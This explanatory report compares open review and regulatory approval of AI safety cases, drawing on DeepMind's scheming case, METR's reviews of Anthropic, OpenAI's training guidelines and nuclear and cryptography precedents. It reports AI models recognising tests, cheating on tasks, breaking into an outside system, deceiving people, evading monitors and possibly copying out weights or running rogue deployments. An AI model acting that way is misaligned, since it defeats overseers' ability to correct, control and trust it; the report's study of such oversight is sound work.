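# Public and scientific review versus regulatory approval of AI safety cases

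## What an AI safety case is, and two ways to judge one

An AI safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use in a stated way. The company that built the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as whether to release a model to the public. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in industries where a failure can kill people. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice later spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also begun writing safety cases or something close to them.

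People disagree about who should judge these arguments. Under open review, the developer publishes its safety case for scientists and the public to criticise, but they cannot block the system. Under regulatory approval, the developer may not proceed until a public authority accepts the case or equivalent evidence. The choice affects how much outsiders see, how much the judges know, how long a release takes and who is accountable for mistakes.

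### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, if possible as a number. In the paper's sample case, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The arguments form a tree, in which a top claim rests on sub-claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. The scope sets out who will use the system, with which safeguards and for how long.

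The reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. So a developer has to explain why passing the usual tests means that the risk is low enough, not just show that it ran them.

An assumption is a condition that the argument takes as given. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. The developer must either answer a defeater or accept it as remaining risk.

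An invented example shows how the parts fit. A company called Larch has trained a coding model and wants its own engineers to start using it, which the industry calls internal deployment. Larch worries that the model might copy its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to a computer outside the company. Its safety case could look like this:

- Top claim: over six months of use by Larch's engineers, the chance that the model copies out its weights unnoticed is below 1 in 100.
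  - Sub-claim: the model will make at most five attempts.
    - Evidence: Larch found no attempts in the logs of a three-month trial.
    - Assumption: engineers will use the model much as they did in the trial.
  - Sub-claim: the network barrier stops at least 99 attempts in 100.
    - Evidence: testers told the model to break out 300 times, and it failed every time.
    - Assumption: the model was really trying.
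  - Sub-claim: when an attempt does get through, monitoring software catches it 9 times in 10, soon enough for staff to cut the connection.
    - Evidence: the software caught 180 of 200 break-outs that testers staged.
    - Assumption: real break-outs would look like the staged ones.

Five attempts, times 1/100, times 1/10, comes to 1 in 200, which is half the risk that Larch allows itself. (Larch claims 99 in 100 for the barrier, and not perfection, because 300 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty if the true leak rate were 1 in 100.)

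A reviewer then looks for defeaters. One is that the model may have recognised the tests and held back. Larch can address this by training a copy of the model to try as hard as it can, then repeating the 300 attempts. A more serious problem is that Larch multiplied 1/100 by 1/10 as though the two failures were independent, but an attempt sophisticated enough to get past the barrier is probably also hard to spot. If the software catches only half of those attempts, the risk rises to 1 in 40 and the top claim is false. Larch must then test further, add a safeguard or withdraw the claim. If Larch also can't rule out an engineer deliberately helping the model, it records this as a remaining risk.

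In the example, the conclusion no longer held even though every test result stayed the same. A reviewer needs the reasoning as well as the results to find a fault like that, which is the main advantage of having developers write out the argument.

A safety case also expires. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools and a set amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new one. Safety engineers expect to maintain a safety case from the first design decisions until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues, who come from that field, think AI researchers have adopted too little of this practice. AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of a finished model that found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering choices made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is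 only one part of the argument. They worry about "paper safety", in which the safety case rubber-stamps a decision already made.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little hard evidence either way. They also report that some critics think safety cases give false comfort because good ones are so difficult to write and check.

### Writing, reviewing and deciding

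Buhl and colleagues distinguish three roles in a safety case. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board of directors, a regulator or another decision-maker determines whether the system goes ahead. Buhl and colleagues add that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews and decides. Public discussion often confuses these roles, so news of an "independent review" sounds like news of independent control.

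A company can also do all three jobs itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

An outside review need not change who decides. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

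### Who writes safety cases now

Google DeepMind has published a complete safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly works towards goals its developers did not intend. The company's researchers argue that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a top human performer, which they set at the 95th percentile. They built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, ran them on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concluded that those models reached neither level. Because the claims, tests and results are all public, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) could examine the argument in detail from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. However, an argument from inability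 covers only the models tested, and it weakens as models improve.

Google publishes something looser for individual models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company works out which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios matter, and states that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

Anthropic writes risk reports, in which a developer gathers the evidence for and against serious risk from its models without having to argue that they are safe. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which means models acting against their developers' intentions, is structured like a safety case. It has eight numbered claims, several of them split into sub-claims, then a list of limitations and an overall assessment of risk. But the claims carry labels such as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and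 Anthropic does not have to conclude that its models are "safe enough". It can also report that a risk has increased. The August report raised the company's estimate of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

Anthropic has committed to a new risk report every three to six months, and August's was the second. The public version has passages removed to protect trade secrets or dangerous information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for severe risks, covers what it may redact and how outside reviewers are involved. The rules on outside review have tightened somewhat. Version 3 of the policy spoke of "work[ing] towards a practice of" comprehensive public review, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible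 Scaling Policy v3*. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Even so, the GovAI analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* found that the reports "largely rely on self-reporting", and METR's review does little to change that, since it was based on the report alone.

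In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone to contain its strongest systems. On September 28 it published a paper on safety documentation for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

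The September guidelines set out what should go into such a case. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and run live monitoring that can pause a model before it does harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

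By November 18, OpenAI had turned the aspiration into a procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and reports that its new requirements were slowing releases. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's staff and another before public release. This is nearer to what Feakins and colleagues ask for, because scrutiny begins during training rather than just before release. The wording on oversight is less firm, since OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often that happens.

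OpenAI has published the guidelines, the November account of its process, and a system card for each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, along with threat models and safeguards. A safety case would add the reasoning for why such results show that a model is "safe enough", and OpenAI shares some of that reasoning with a few outsiders instead of the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as third-party assessors, which are outside organisations that receive non-public information so that they can check a developer's claims. Transluce is to receive "safety case documentation" for its study of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to the announcement as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He adds that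 the first engagement lasts six weeks and that Transluce cannot share with the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Publication or permission

The clearest statement of the case for open review came earlier, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had disagreed about SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024. They wrote the paper to set out what they could both support. It proposes that developers publish their safety cases, with redactions where needed. It also proposes that developers disclose major new capabilities when they first observe them and publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and that whistleblowers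 be protected.

Kokotajlo and Ball wrote that these cases would "not be subject to regulatory approval". Scientists and the public would evaluate them and offer feedback. Kokotajlo and Ball argued that knowledge of the most advanced systems is concentrated in a few companies, so legislators could pass an ill-informed law or fail to pass a necessary one, and the public cannot deliberate about systems it knows nothing about. They also thought transparency rules would have less downside than other rules and win wider support.

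They said each measure in their proposal could be a voluntary commitment or a legal requirement. A government could therefore require a developer to publish its safety case and still have no say over the system.

A developer that needs regulatory approval has to wait until the authority answers, whereas one that only publishes its safety case can go ahead if nobody objects. The second developer may go ahead even if people do object, with some damage to its reputation. An authority can also demand passages that a company would never publish, and keep them confidential. Whether a safety case is published is therefore separate from whether anyone can block the developer, and all four combinations exist somewhere.

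| | The reviewer cannot block the system | The reviewer can block the system |
|---|---|---|
| The case is public | Google DeepMind's case on scheming, which any researcher may criticise | A US nuclear power plant: the applicant's safety analysis report is a public record, minus trade secrets and security details, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license the plant before it runs |
| The case is not public | OpenAI's safety cases: Transluce reads documentation, and OpenAI decides | A British offshore oil platform: the regulator must accept the operator's safety case before the platform runs, and the operator need not publish it |

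The two examples with a power to block come from older industries. The nuclear one also shows that a country can have both Kokotajlo and Ball's public document and a regulator's veto over the same system. Anthropic's risk reports fall between the rows on the left, since the public reads a redacted text while METR read the internal one. The more a developer redacts, the less the public can review, because outside critics can only find fault with the steps left in the published text.

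## How open review works and what it has found

Open review of a safety case works much like the review of a scientific paper, except that the system the case covers is often already in use. The developer publishes the case, usually with some redactions. Outsiders read it and publish a list of defeaters. The developer may reply, and may then revise the case, the safeguards or its plans for the model. Some laws now require developers to publish safety documents, but the later steps are almost always voluntary, so the process ends when someone declines to take the next step.

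### Where the process can stop

A developer can prevent open review by keeping its safety case private, as OpenAI largely does. Even a developer that publishes its case may not say what it used the case for. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's case on scheming, could not tell whether Google had relied on it in releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), mentions an internal council that looks at safety results and "informs release decisions", but outsiders cannot tell from this which documents the council read.

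Redactions may remove a step that the conclusion depends on. Anthropic marks where it cuts text, so readers at least know where the gaps are. For its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also planned to show the missing text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviews a company's redactions, it asks what kind of material the company cut, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether the cuts strike a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any missing passage is relevant to a point that METR disputes.

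Someone with the right skills then has to find time to review the safety case. One round of review took Barrett and colleagues about four person-months, and they leave open whether anyone could do it quickly enough under commercial pressure.

Critics who finish a review may get no answer from the developer. Barrett's team had so little contact with DeepMind that they spent much of their effort filling in material missing from the published case, such as an analysis of how the model might cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for that material first. They also worried that published criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases, so they tried to keep theirs constructive.

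Revision is the last step, and a developer can revise the safety case without changing the model. By then, the developer may also have replaced the model with a newer one.

### Six reviewers and DeepMind's scheming case

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both the expert stealth and the situational awareness that harmful scheming would require. Lacking either one would have been enough to rule out such scheming.

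Six people reviewed the argument, each for about a day a week over three months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. The reviewers had contact with DeepMind only before they began, when Mary Phuong of DeepMind clarified what the top claim meant, and near the end, when DeepMind could comment on a draft.

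The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Under this method, reviewers should accept a conclusion only when no credible doubt remains that could overturn it. They search every step of the case for such doubts, called defeaters, and then build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the developer has not shown the system to be safe. Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view.

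Barrett and colleagues had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, and had written elsewhere that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also said that the case covered internal deployment without saying who would use the model. The users could be the AI lab alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search.

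Car makers decide how much rigour a component needs by asking how bad a failure would be, how often people would be exposed to it and whether anyone could control it in time. The reviewers used the same three questions to place Gemini's internal deployment in the high-criticality range, so they held its safety case to the standard that engineers apply to systems that can kill people.

#### The main defeater

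DeepMind bases its claim that severe harm requires expert stealth on a comparison with human staff. It argues that companies' oversight of their employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The argument depends mainly on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

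One counterexample would refute that premise, and the reviewers offered two. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything, but someone had access to a sensitive route into live systems and the ordinary checks failed.

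Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so their argument rests on CrowdStrike. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could answer that accidents show a harmful change can slip through, while aiming one at a chosen target without being stopped is harder. But the premise covers any harm people under oversight can cause, including by mistake. An AI that wanted to do damage could also disguise a deliberate fault as a careless one.

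If that premise fails, a low score on stealth tests no longer shows that a model cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind's conclusion depends on situational awareness alone. The reviewers found little support for that part of the argument either. DeepMind had described its evidence as expert consensus and cited two papers, but the reviewers read those papers as establishing only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that a model needs a "basic" level of it to do severe harm. They added that a model could cause such harm simply by being unreliable, without any scheming.

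#### How much the tests showed

The reviewers then asked how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its claims. They used confirmation theory, in which a result supports a claim to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model without expert stealth fails a test 95% of the time. A model that could deceive staff in a real company might still fail it 60% of the time, because the test is short and artificial. A reader who started at even odds should be only about 61% confident, after one failure, that the model lacks expert stealth. The failure is much better evidence for the narrower claim that the model cannot do tasks like the one in the test.

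Barrett and colleagues gave no such figures because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been subjective. Instead, they graded the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini did not reliably show expert stealth or situational awareness on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only "weak confirmation" of the claim that matters, that the model lacked those abilities in real deployment. The two members who did the grading found that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but that the grades themselves were of little direct use.

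#### The counter-cases and the missing documents

The reviewers built three counter-cases. In the first, they argued that DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests, that the situational awareness tests covered a narrow range, and that the five stealth tests were not fully independent of one another. They also noted that DeepMind had not specified which tools or how much accumulated context the model would have when staff used it. They made a broader objection, drawn from other safety-critical industries, that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect cannot by themselves support a high-stakes decision.

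The second concerns human oversight, which DeepMind relied on without explaining what it would involve day to day. An AI is harder to supervise than an employee because it works faster, many copies of it may make the same mistake at once, and it can produce more output than people can realistically check. Supervisors also have weaknesses, such as trusting the AI too readily or growing numb to alerts.

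In the third, the reviewers argue that DeepMind offered evidence only about the product, not the organisation. Regulators of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices also expect evidence of how a company designs, builds and operates the product. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint, that AI developers rely too heavily on tests of finished models.

The published case left out much of what the reviewers wanted, and they could not tell whether the missing material existed. The case did not describe the full system around the model, provide a structured list of hazards or set a numerical target for reducing risk. DeepMind had listed several defeaters and judged that the case would still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risk those defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

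At the end, the reviewers reread the doubts they had noted on first reading. Many of the main problems were already there, and the reviewers with the most experience in AI and safety engineering had spotted the most. They ran out of time to fully examine a few early doubts, including that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A few days of expert reading may therefore catch a good share of the problems in a safety case. Most of the four person-months went into defining the problems precisely and supplying what DeepMind had left out.

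The review came too late to affect the decision. DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but the review is dated April 27, 2026. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and open-sourcing its tests. They described the gaps they found as typical of the field and recommended that all frontier developers publish their cases.

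### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access to Anthropic than Barrett's team had to DeepMind. It has read unredacted drafts, asked follow-up questions and then published its views, so its reviews combine elements of open review and third-party assessment.

#### The pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

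METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers about ten weeks of work. METR saw the full draft, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier assessments. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its judgement would depend and asked the company to confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency.

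The checklist exposed a factual error. Anthropic had argued partly from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intent, but it becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for leaving such signs out. Anthropic first said that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A critic with only the public text could not have caught the error, because it concerned a fact about training and not the logic of the argument.

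An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had fixed problems in its report. METR still disagreed on one important point. It thought that Opus 4 might hold simple misaligned aims "instinctively", without ever writing them out, and that Anthropic's tests would not necessarily reveal this. But METR agreed that the overall risk was low, largely because the model was not very capable.

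#### Claude Opus 4.6

Weak capabilities gave METR less reassurance in its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The review began on February 11, when Anthropic shared a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent its criticisms on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One change was to Anthropic's explanation of where misaligned goals might come from, which METR had criticized for looking mainly at reinforcement learning and neglecting earlier stages of training.

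Two major disagreements remained. Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios to show that the model had no dangerous goals, but METR thought the model could probably recognise many of them as tests. The model had also cheated on METR's own tasks. On one set of long programming problems, it cheated in more than 10% of runs, likely over twice its predecessor's rate.

The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again, which may have put some pressure on them.

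Some of the exchange was left out of the public report. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could slip a suspicious task past a monitor, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

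METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is awkward support for a safety case because it exists only after the decision that the case should inform.

METR's March review was also incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. METR could not have considered this in March because Anthropic did not yet know about it, though METR had warned that there might be troubling behaviour nobody had detected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this and three similar incidents. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet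 access, so the incident is not clear proof of bad intent.

#### Automated research

METR's sharpest criticism came in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which covers the danger that AI could take over scientific research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, again relying on the survey of 16 staff. METR obtained the questionnaire. The most reassuring answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance and one who saw almost none would have ticked the same box. The survey's introduction also described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing nudged staff towards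 answers that made the model look less capable.

Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. A second round of questions revealed that one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted again never gave a direct answer. After the first round, in March, METR had accepted that all five had changed their minds. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and published one review of the existing text and another that allowed for the expected changes.

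METR judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and on months without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

#### The August 2026 report

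Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's next risk report, but had not used it when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report anyway. The first review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, used only the internal report. The other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

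METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

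Someone who had seen the private version therefore told the public that the report was misleading on an important point, but the public still has to take the size of the error largely on trust.

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have improved over the year. For the reviews published in March, May and October, Anthropic could veto publication, though it never did. On October 15 it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. The six employees may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

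### Four companies at once

METR noticed early that reviewing one model's report at a time is a weak approach, because a company may use its best model internally for months before it releases anything. In a November 2025 progress report, METR planned regular assessments of whole companies instead (METR, 2025). It ran the first in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR negotiated the terms by contract, wrote a private report for each company and published one report of more than 300 pages on all four, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy.

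The assessment looked for loss of control, particularly a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

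METR based this on more than the companies' own arguments. It set agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and collected incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

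A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that watches Anthropic's agents. But METR judged that monitors would have caught the attacks almost at once if they could have read the researcher's private planning notes the way they read a model's written reasoning. That judgment depends on models continuing to reason in text that people can read.

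The arrangement gave METR a view across companies that no reader of published safety cases could have had. In exchange, details about each company went into its private report. The public can use the result to judge how the industry stood in early 2026, but has much less information for judging any one developer.

### What the findings changed

Reviewers found real flaws in all of these documents, but no published account of the reviews describes a finding that made a company delay, restrict or withdraw a model. This is largely because the models that METR and Barrett's team assessed were already in use, at least inside the company. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so even a stricter company would have had no adverse verdict to act on.

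Review led to other kinds of changes. Anthropic corrected claims and added information to its reports. It also found its fourth hacking incident, which METR had not asked about and could not have, only because it was going back through its records to collect transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

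METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have planned the change anyway, but this is the closest example in this record of outsiders changing how a developer handles its models. It followed an attack on a working system rather than a critique of a document.

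### Choosing ciphers in public

Open criticism has more effect when an official body waits for it before deciding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, has worked this way since the 1990s. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a replacement for its ageing standard cipher. Entrants had to publish their complete designs with an analysis, similar to a safety case, of why they should be secure. Researchers, many of them rival entrants, tried to break the designs. NIST accepted 15 candidates, narrowed them to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's data.

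NIST opened a similar contest in 2016 for cryptographic methods that could withstand a future quantum computer, and 69 designs entered the first round. In early 2022, an outside cryptographer, Ward Beullens, showed that he could break Rainbow, a finalist among the digital signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop. Because of this finding, NIST did not select Rainbow.

SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, lasted longer. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea since 2011, and Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a scaled-down version. SIKE came through three rounds, and in July 2022 NIST chose four other designs to standardise and kept SIKE for a fourth round of study.

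About a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). Their program recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core, and it broke even the strongest version in less than a day. The attack used a 1997 theorem from pure mathematics that earlier attackers had not thought to apply. SIKE's designers accepted the result and told people not to use SIKE.

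Capable people had tried and failed for eleven years to break the idea behind SIKE, but that had not shown it was safe. NIST had held SIKE back, though, so it lost a candidate and did not have to recall a standard already in use. A lack of serious criticism is even weaker evidence that a safety case is sound, because far fewer people have tried to break any safety case.

Cryptographers also have an easier job than reviewers of AI safety cases. The contest rules required entrants to publish everything, so critics faced no redactions. An attack on a cipher is a program that anyone can run, so a working attack leaves little to dispute. Barrett and colleagues could show that DeepMind's evidence was weak, but they had no way to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

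## How regulators approve safety cases in other industries, and how that has failed

Under regulatory approval, specialists at a public authority look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case's argument might fail. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes enough of this work for an outsider to follow one reactor's safety case from submission to retirement.

### One reactor, from cracks to closure

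Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, had two gas-cooled reactors run by the energy company EDF. Each core was a stack of about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and for the control rods that shut the reactor down. Radiation shrinks graphite over the decades until the bricks crack. Engineers had long expected this, but they worried that cracked bricks could shift and bend a channel, so that a control rod would jam when operators needed it, most likely in an earthquake.

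The safety case in force in 2018 argued that the core would still work safely with 700 cracked bricks, and set a working limit of 350. That March, an inspection of Reactor 3 found more than 350. EDF's predictions did not account for a cracking brick being able to crack its neighbours. The reactor stayed off while EDF wrote a new case.

EDF needed the agreement of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to restart it. A British nuclear site licence requires the operator to have a procedure for changing the plant or its safety case, and ONR can use that procedure to forbid a change until ONR agrees to it. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) records how it reached its decision.

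In its new argument, EDF pessimistically predicted how many bricks would have cracked after six more months, showed that the core could still function with far more damage than that, and pointed to the margin between the two. But EDF had also raised the tolerable number of cracked bricks from 700 to 1,331 and dropped the working limit. This looks like a company loosening a rule it had just broken. EDF said its models had improved, and ONR's graphite specialist accepted the change because the margin was still large.

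| | Predicted after 6 months | Predicted after 12 months | Level EDF argued was tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| Bricks with two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

ONR's specialist asked EDF to redo its predictions with newer inspection results from the station's other reactor, and ONR's advisers made independent predictions to compare with EDF's.

The hardest questions were about earthquakes. The safety case had to hold in an earthquake so strong that it is expected only once in 10,000 years. While revising its model of the building, EDF had found that such an earthquake would rock the core as well as shake it, and that some of the keys locking the bricks together could be 45% weaker than it had assumed. Overloaded keys might therefore crack more bricks during the earthquake, when the control rods had to go in. The specialist wanted a more substantial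 answer than EDF first gave. EDF then calculated that an earthquake could add up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks. With the 49 already predicted, that made about 150, half of the tolerable 300.

ONR agreed to the restart in August 2020, but only until the fuel had released a fixed amount of energy, which meant about six months of running. After that, EDF would have to inspect the core again and write another safety case. The graphite specialist thought that EDF's method was close to the limit of what it could justify, and asked that any later case list its main uncertainties and put a number on their combined effect. ONR logged the request in a database to check whether EDF complied. It announced the decision publicly and published the specialist's detailed assessment.

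In April 2021, ONR allowed both reactors to run for a final period of about six months (ONR, 2021). EDF stopped generating there in 2022 and began removing the fuel under two further safety cases, which ONR had also approved. Those cases lapsed in April 2025, when EDF had removed the last of the fuel.

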